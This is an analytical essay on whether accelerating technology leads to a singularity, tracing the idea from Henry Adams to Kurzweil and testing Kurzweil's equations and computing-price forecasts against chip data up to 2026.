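# Does accelerating technological growth lead to a singularity, and could it be avoided?

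## What is a technological singularity, and who says one is coming?

A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for human affairs to continue as before. Most people who expect one think that greater-than-human intelligence will cause it, either in machines or in people with technologically enhanced minds. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers to more or less merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to say that the singularity was close or had already started.

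People use "singularity" to mean different things, and a good reason to expect one may not be a reason to expect another.

### From coal to superhuman machines

The historian Henry Adams made much of the argument from growth more than a century ago, without using the word "singularity". In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by the world's coal output and roughly estimated that the power people drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship once per decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered close enough. Extending the doublings forward, he predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that the human mind "would need to jump" to keep up with such forces. He also saw that growth might slow, writing that if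 the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

In 1909 Adams put dates on the jump, in an essay that his brother Brooks later published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the one before. The "mechanical" phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years and the next about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. The rule is flawed whatever the starting date, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, and the square root of that is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of seventeen.

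The word "singularity", in this sense, comes second hand from the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Ulam (1958), in a long obituary titled *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about technology's ever faster progress, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history. After that point, people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased this in one sentence, without giving a date or reasons or mentioning thinking machines, but later writers have relied on it heavily. Ulam also recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, and was wrong.

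The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that whoever could build a human-level machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value to the world above that of the economist Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might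 also make the human race redundant.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of a machine more intelligent than humans. In a 1983 magazine piece, excerpted in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that at that stage he called the technical process that would bring this about both unpredictable and unimportant.

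Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) described in *Technological Singularity* how a singularity could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users; people and computers might become so closely linked that together they count as superhuman; or biology might improve the brain itself. Most of these routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorb.

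Kurzweil based his case for a singularity on the growth curve of technology. He argued that any single technology levels off but another takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

### Faster change, a horizon, an explosion

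Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI risk, complained that people had mashed three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". His division of the term into those three ideas is still the most useful one.

*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its bold form, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, the growth follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon*, named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light returns, is the idea that people cannot see past the arrival of minds better than their own. In its bold form, you would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know its next move. Good's *intelligence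 explosion* is a feedback loop in which cleverer minds build minds that are cleverer still. In its bold form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones, before physical limits stop it.

The modest forms of these ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky observed that the bold forms tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trend to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that superhuman designers will work at the same pace as human ones. The first assumption contradicts the event horizon idea, and the second contradicts the intelligence explosion idea.

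Each of these could also happen without the others. Ordinary human engineers could keep doubling technology for a century along a curve that anyone can extrapolate, roughly as coal output did for sixty years in Adams's example. A single incomprehensible mind could appear after decades of slow progress and never build a successor, which would make the future unpredictable without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could start while technology was otherwise stagnant, if somebody found the right design, and it need not make everything after it unpredictable. For example, a spectator who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

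In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) finds that every careful account of a singularity includes acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity, or break in history. He also cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the first two but rejects the break because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier appearances of complex things. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything Kurzweil says about machines and still deny that a break in history is coming. Eden adds that people argue at cross purposes about whose intelligence is meant. Those who picture machines overtaking us usually fear the event, while those who picture enhanced humans usually look forward to it.

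### The claims of 2026

AI leaders have recently been just as loose with the term. "We are now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026. Elon Musk posted much the same thing that week. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had spoken in May of standing in the "foothills", while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In October, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers in a lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting to expect rapid change. He thinks it is evident that we are in the early stages (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026).

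All of these men run or helped to found companies that build AI, so what each of them means matters more than how many of them say it. Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, while Altman's is gradual. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, quotes a 2025 essay in which Altman saw only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then help even more. Altman distinguished this from an AI that updates its own code autonomously. In his version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, people stay in control and daily life looks normal. Almost any new capability can then pass for another sign that the singularity has begun, which makes the claim hard to test.

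The explosion offers a better test, since one can check who is doing the research. Axios reported that in August 2026 humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres, though parts of the loop were emerging. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea of a threshold. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines advance unevenly along them, and he doubts that our descendants will single out any one moment. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the change to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the horizon and everything still seems the same. If he is right, the fact that life still seems ordinary is no evidence against Altman's view, but Altman's feeling that this is the moment is not much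 evidence for it either.

### Five ways to grow

How far a growth trend supports any of this depends on the kind of growth, and everyday speech calls almost every steep curve exponential.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals but never reaches infinity. In double exponential growth, the percentage itself rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity is still finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the size of the quantity, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as a population of bacteria does when it runs short of food.

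In the table every quantity starts at 1.

| Kind of growth | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 each period) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential (doubles each period) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential (one doubling, then two, then four, and so on) | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion | a number of 308 digits |
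| Hyperbolic (rate proportional to size) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite | no meaningful value |
| S-curve (ceiling at 100) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the five for three periods and becomes infinite two periods later. The S-curve starts so close to the exponential that slightly noisy measurements would make them hard to tell apart, but by period 10 the exponential is more than ten times larger. A record of past growth may therefore fit several futures. Size alone does not make a singularity. Adams gave his mechanical phase the value 1,296, squared it for the twentieth century, and called the result "a straight line to infinity", but the square is 1,679,616, a finite number.

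### The argument, step by step

Put together from Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, the case for a coming singularity runs like this:

1. Technology, and computing above all, has grown exponentially for a long time.
2. When one method reaches its limits, new methods will take over and keep the growth going.
3. Enough computing power will yield machines with human-level intelligence and, soon afterwards, superhuman intelligence.
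4. Superhuman intelligence will speed up technological progress still further.
5. Therefore a rupture in human affairs will come within decades.

Premise 1 is about the past, and people can check it against records. Premise 2 is a forecast. Premise 3 infers intelligence from the amount of hardware, and Vinge knew that this step was weak. He expected the software to take many false starts. He also reported that a minority of participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He wrote that if people could not automate the design work needed for better hardware, performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s, a sign that no runaway would follow.

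Premise 4 is Good's, and it is plausible as far as it goes, because more and better researchers usually find things sooner. But none of the premises establishes the date or the rupture in the conclusion. The date depends on how strong the speed-up is. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong; Vinge's window runs until 2030. Progress can also be faster than ever without a rupture, which is Chaisson's position, so anyone who predicts one has to show why this acceleration differs from earlier ones.

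A singularity could happen even if the argument from trends is flawed. Good's explosion requires only one machine that is better than people at designing machines, not a long history of exponential growth, so it could come about even if premises 1 and 2 both failed. In Fisher and Severini's account, Bostrom makes the outcome depend on two conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. He calls both likely but neither certain.

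Many believers add that nobody can stop it. Adams thought so in 1904, writing that "resistance to superior mass is futile and fatal". Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government on Earth understood the threat and feared it, because the advantage to whoever went ahead would be too great. This claim is about people and states, and it is independent of the five steps above. All five steps could be sound and societies could still refuse to take the last one, or the research could be impossible to stop and still not lead to a singularity. Vinge did allow that people can choose some of the starting conditions, since even the largest avalanche starts with small things. In the same fortnight as Altman's announcement, according to Shivam, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development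 in case that becomes necessary.

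## What does the law of accelerating returns claim?

The law of accelerating returns holds that evolution, including that of technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. It underlies the first two premises of the argument for a singularity, that computing has long grown exponentially and that new methods will keep it growing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, supported it with equations and a curve fitted to data from a century of calculating machines.

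Kurzweil argues that forecasters expect the coming decades to bring change at today's pace because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. By his estimate, the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He also expects a century of progress in the next 25 years. He gets exactly that if each decade is counted at the speed it reaches at its end: ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the 25 years hold about 67 years of progress and the century about 15,000. Both methods assume that technology as a whole has a measurable rate of progress, and that assumption matters more than the difference between their results.

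### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. In the first, each stage produces methods that are used to create the next. DNA provided a record of evolution's experiments, so later steps went faster. Eventually, a species with both reasoning and a thumb began to make technology. In a talk published on the website Edge, he gives computer design as a recent example. Engineers built the first computers with pencil and paper, screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, engineers set a few high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

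The second feedback loop is economic. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it. Kurzweil argues that this adds a second level of growth and makes overall growth double exponential.

Both loops plainly exist in computing, but neither determines the rate of growth. Better tools make the next improvement easier to find, while the easy improvements get used up. Growth stays exponential only if better tools make up for the loss of easy improvements, and the law assumes that they do.

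### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that no single method improves forever. Each paradigm, his word for one technical method, follows an S-curve. He treats Moore's law in this way. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, and Kurzweil expected that to stop by 2019. What he expects to continue is the growth of price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. He plotted 49 calculators and computers on this measure and counted five paradigms since 1890:

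1. electromechanical calculators, which the US Census used in 1890
2. relay-based machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
4. computers built from separate transistors, used in the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, from about 1958

The growth sped up across these changes. By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

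In his talk on Edge, Kurzweil explains how one paradigm gives way to the next. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios and other small markets, so computer makers had something to switch to. Kurzweil says that when people see a method nearing its end, they put more effort into finding a successor. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

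This is a good explanation of why people look for a successor, but it does not show that they will find one or that it will be good enough. A chain of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only under special conditions. Suppose that every paradigm lasts 20 years and multiplies price-performance by 1,000. Price-performance then doubles about every two years for as long as the chain lasts. If the paradigms arrive on the same schedule but multiply it by 1,000, then 100, then 10, growth slows down. The double exponential growth that Kurzweil claims requires each paradigm to deliver its thousandfold gain faster than the last, or to deliver a larger gain. So the law depends on the size and timing of inventions that nobody has made yet, and the evidence from computing consists of four changes of paradigm in one industry.

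The usual objection to any exponential forecast is that resources run out. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiplied exponentially until food and space became scarce. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing order of the process itself, meaning the better tools each stage leaves behind. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which keeps supplying new options through mutations and changing environments in biology, and through human ingenuity and shifting markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

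The reply succeeds against the rabbit comparison because using an idea does not use it up. But his second feedback loop needs money, and the factories and electricity it buys, all of which are limited. Spending on computers can grow faster than the economy for a long time, but not once it makes up the whole economy.

### The equations

The model has three variables. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed:

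V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and C1 and C2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows at a constant percentage rate, so knowledge and computing speed both grow exponentially.

His data showed the percentage itself rising, so he added a fourth variable, N, for the amount people spend on computation. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, and he assumes that N grows exponentially. If a is the growth rate of spending and k combines the other constants, the equation becomes:

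dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now k·e^(at), which rises exponentially. If W0 is the knowledge at the start, the solution is:

W = W0·exp((k/a)·(e^(at) − 1))

This is a double exponential: the formula has one exponential inside another.

Kurzweil printed a different solution in 2001. Apart from other constants, it is (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t), which he calls a double exponential. But the exponents multiply, so the expression equals C3^(C6·C7·t²), an ordinary exponential of t squared, and its growth rate rises in a straight line. If the rate has doubled after ten years, it will be three times the original after twenty, whereas a double exponential's would be four times. Kurzweil (2005) thanks Paul Linsay in *The Singularity Is Near* for reviewing the book's mathematics, and the appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), corrects the error by using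 a true double exponential.

A larger problem remains after the correction. The second level of growth comes entirely from N, and the roboticist Hans Moravec objected that Kurzweil assumes the growth of N instead of deriving it. According to the second feedback loop, spending rises because computers get better, so N ought to depend on V. In the equations, N depends only on time, so spending would keep growing at the same rate even if computers stopped improving. A model that made N depend on V could produce a different kind of growth. If spending levelled off, Kurzweil's equation would give only simple exponential growth.

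The first loop does little to explain the first half of the curve. In the model, computers produce the knowledge that goes into better computers. But price-performance was already doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, when engineers designed their machines with pencil and paper and tabulating machines could have done little to help. Something else must have driven this early growth, such as progress in electrical engineering generally or demand from governments and businesses, and the equations include neither.

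### The fitted curve and its dates

Kurzweil did not take his forecasts from the printed algebra. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

log10(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The left-hand side is roughly the number of zeros in the computing speed. The year is in an exponent on the right-hand side, so the number of zeros grows exponentially. This makes the equation a true double exponential, unlike the formula in t squared. The double exponential gives the following values.

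| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

To turn these speeds into dates, he estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that speed around 2023, and one cent buys it around 2037. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, which together perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the same formula, $1,000 buys that speed around 2049, and one cent buys it around 2059. For the years from 2000 on, he also assumed a simpler type of calculation, suited to imitating neurons, which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than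 the conventional type.

Kurzweil is right that when growth is fast, even a large error in the brain estimate doesn't move the dates much. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, half the earlier figure, and still gives 2023 as the date. Simulating every detail in every connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more, and the formula gives a date of around 2031 for that.

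Errors in the shape of the curve shift the dates more. A curve of the t-squared type, drawn through the formula's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000, stays within a factor of about 1.5 of the formula throughout the twentieth century, a small gap on a chart where speeds rise more than a hundred-trillionfold. But it reaches the level of one human brain around 2027, and that of all human brains around 2060, eleven years after the formula does. The two curves are hard to tell apart using twentieth-century records, so the more distant dates depend a good deal on the choice of formula.

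The fitted curve also disagrees with the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate of computing is proportional to N, so ten times the spending means ten times the growth rate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that Kurzweil expected yearly spending on computation to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. The model therefore implies that the growth rate would rise tenfold in those 25 years, but the fitted curve's growth rate rises by only about 36 percent over any 25 years. The data do show growth speeding up in the twentieth century, but much more gradually than the model predicts.

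If the formula held until 2100, $1,000 would then buy about 10⁵⁸ calculations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and under the formula $1,000 would buy more than that from around 2090. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy more than 40,000 tonnes of matter, all computing at the physical limit. Kurzweil states that computing will not approach such limits this century, but that can be true only if growth slows well before the century ends, which contradicts his formula.

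### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil calls hardware as fast as a brain "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, and he considers the software even more important. He expects the software in time mainly because he thinks engineers can copy the brain. Brain scanners were improving with every generation, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries by about 2030 and record every connection from close up. Researchers were already turning what they knew about the brain into working programs. His example is Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, which follows five parallel pathways in the brain and can locate and identify sounds in real time.

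Kurzweil also argues that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them repetitive, so the brain's initial design fits into roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. But this figure measures only the information needed to start growing a brain, inside a body that already has the machinery to read the instructions, and not how hard a grown brain is to understand. Kurzweil himself estimates that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex.

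Kurzweil also argues that once a machine reaches human level, it will "necessarily soar past it". People cannot copy what they know into one another's heads, so each person who learns French has to do the work again. Kurzweil's company spent years training one computer to recognize speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and after that anybody could download the result in seconds. Computers are also much faster than neurons and remember facts perfectly. The point about copying is strong because once one machine can do a job, any number of machines can do it, but it only applies after somebody has built the first one.

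Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, because the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases double about once a year. AI Impacts notes that he never compares this growth with that of hardware or estimates when the understanding will be sufficient. Twice as much data about the brain need not mean twice as much understanding of it, and nobody knows how many doublings would be enough. AI Impacts also points out that machines can be better than people in some respects without being better overall.

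In the essay, Kurzweil also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who would make a year "like a millennium". These enhanced minds would improve themselves, which is the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion. Yet the fitted curve runs smoothly through the 2030s and 2040s, with no jump when such minds take over the research. Either the curve is far too slow, or these minds are less productive than he supposes and speed up progress hardly more than human engineers did.

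Kurzweil writes that "from a mathematical perspective, there is no discontinuity" in the growth curve, and that growth rates remain finite. The singularity is the period when change becomes too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow, and it would look like a break only to them. He had to choose a threshold for when this happens because the equations don't determine one.

### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

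Kurzweil (2005) combines his hardware and software forecasts to estimate when AI will reach human level. In *So what is the singularity?*, a set of questions and answers explaining his books, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, three years ahead of the formula. He thinks scientists will have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Allowing a few more years to combine the two, he expects machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. His test is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges exchange written messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass it by 2029, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

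Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on hardware alone. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains. Kurzweil says this is not yet the singularity because it does not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the $1 trillion spent each year buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He sets the singularity at that point, in 2045.

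Nothing in the calculation explains why a billion is the right number, which is just the number of $1,000 lots in a trillion dollars. AI Impacts asks why a yearly doubling of the world's thinking capacity, which the projection puts in the early 2030s, would not already be a profound disruption. The 2045 date also doesn't match the formula in the 2005 appendix, which has $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049 and about a fortieth of that in 2045. AI Impacts also notes that the argument counts the computers made in a year when it should count all those in use, though this makes little difference if hardware lasts only a few years.

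### What he changed in 2024

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. He stresses that he means "singularity" as a metaphor. To support the 2029 date, he mentions that the combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus reached the same year in May 2022 and has at times been as early as 2026.

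Kurzweil has made the law more modest since 2001, when it covered every evolutionary process. *The Singularity Is Nearer* summarizes it as a claim about information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. His main chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, doesn't show a double exponential. He describes the trend in price-performance as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means simple exponential growth. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, whereas the 2001 formula puts it at eleven months by 2023.

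He also writes that in the early 2020s we entered "the sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve. An exponential has no such part, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axes.

Kurzweil's account of where the software comes from has changed more, and for the better. In 2001 he listed trained neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells, as one of several routes, but he thought copying the brain was more promising. In the sequel, he credits neural networks with the recent breakthroughs. He recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network with a single layer, told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without trying it. Until the mid-2010s, networks with many layers needed more computing power and more examples than anyone had. Between 1969 and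 2016, by Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys rose about 2.8-billion-fold.

This supports the step from computing power to intelligence better than anything in the 2001 essay. An idea from the 1960s began to work once computers were cheap enough, and nobody had to scan a brain first. Kurzweil also credits new algorithms and very large collections of data. Still, machines could learn much of the software that he once expected engineers to copy from the brain.

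With the slower doubling time, the calculation behind 2045 no longer gives that date. Even if $1,000 bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, as the formula predicted, reaching 10²⁶ would take 33 more doublings. At sixteen months each, they would last until about 2067. The sequel keeps the 2045 date but uses a different measure, predicting that people who connect their brains to computers will by then have extended their minds by a factor of many millions.

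## Has computing followed the curve Kurzweil predicted?

The price of computing has kept falling exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted in 2001. His formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, which he later estimated to be the speed of the human brain. According to his own data, $1,000 bought about an eightieth of that in 2023. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than the hardware forecast it was based on.

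### The forecast for 2023

The main chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book plots the best price-performance that any machine had achieved by each date. The last machine plotted is a Google AI chip, the TPU v5e, which he puts at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the blog Letters from Prometheus, compares Kurzweil's forecast with the book's data table and also finds a shortfall of roughly a hundredfold.

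The 130 billion figure depends on a guess about the chip's price. The chip can do 393 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, so Kurzweil must have assumed a price of about $3,000. Google doesn't sell the chip, and outside estimates run from $3,000 to $6,000. At $6,000, the shortfall would double.

The 2024 figure is in 2023 dollars. If Kurzweil's forecast is in 2001 dollars, its $1,000 is equivalent to about $1,700 in 2023, because US consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over that period. Adjusting for this reduces the shortfall from a factor of 80 to a factor of about 50.

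Most of the gap opened after 2005. In the sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, adjusted for inflation, as it did when the first book came out. The formula gives an increase of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, twenty times as much.

The curve is so steep that a shortfall by a factor of 80 amounts to a delay of only a few years. The formula reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, so by this measure computing in 2023 was six years behind. Computing power equal to a brain's cost about $77,000 instead of the predicted $1,000.

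### Which machine, and which calculation?

The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on the machine chosen. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for video games, can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000, three times the figure for Google's chip, and would cut the shortfall to a factor of about 15 after inflation. All of these are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

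The number format also matters, because chips process shorter numbers faster. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same card performs only an eighth as many operations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, but cautions that AI developers usually train with shorter, faster formats. It also leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

Kurzweil has a possible defence, because his figures from 2000 on are for simple, neuron-like calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. His forecast for conventional arithmetic in 2023 would then be about 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000. An AMD graphics card that sold for $270 that year came close, with 8 × 10¹³ at 32-bit precision. On this reading, he was right about conventional computing but overestimated the saving from simpler calculations. AI chips do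 the simple type he had in mind when they use 8-bit operations to multiply signals by the strengths of connections in a neural network. On the RTX 4090, these operations are only eight times cheaper than 32-bit ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compares chips that use different number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. This treats chips fairly but leaves out any gain from switching to shorter numbers. Performance per dollar still varies widely between chips. In the second quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market. Part of that difference arises because Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes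 Nvidia's profit.

Counting arithmetic operations may also be the wrong way to measure computing power. Epoch has estimated how many requests the world's AI chips could handle at once when running AI agents, a job that depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The estimate is theoretical, though, and in a test with one large model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the calculated speed.

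### How quickly is computing getting cheaper?

In Epoch's latest figures, performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes the eleven-month doubling time that the formula gives for 2023.

Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, so the measured rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year, matching Kurzweil's rate, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison supports the three-year average. The GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

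Older estimates vary just as much. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus found that performance per dollar grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that it grew tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter of a century, but slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the last six to eight years of that period.

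| Period | What the estimate covers | Source | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2001 | Standard mix of additions and multiplications | Nordhaus | 1.6 years |
| About 1990–2015 | General computing speed | AI Impacts | 1.2 years |
| About 2008–2015 | Peak 32-bit speed or benchmark scores | AI Impacts | 3 to 5 years |
| 2005–2023 | Best machine up to each date | Kurzweil | 1.3 years |
| 2023–2025 | Average AI chip sold, adjusted for number format | Epoch AI | 1.7 years |
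| 2023 | Forecast of the 2001 formula | Kurzweil | 0.9 years |

All of the measured doubling times are longer than Kurzweil forecast, and they don't get steadily shorter, as they would under double-exponential growth. They do show that growth has been exponential for about eighty years.

### Is the curve still bending upwards?

Some defenders of the curve argue that a few years of data fall within a single paradigm, whose S-curve must eventually flatten, and that only a series going back to 1900 shows the real trend. In one version of the argument, the $270 AMD card still fits the curve on Kurzweil's old chart, and the doubling time is about eleven months and shrinking. Computing would then become roughly 1,000 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential.

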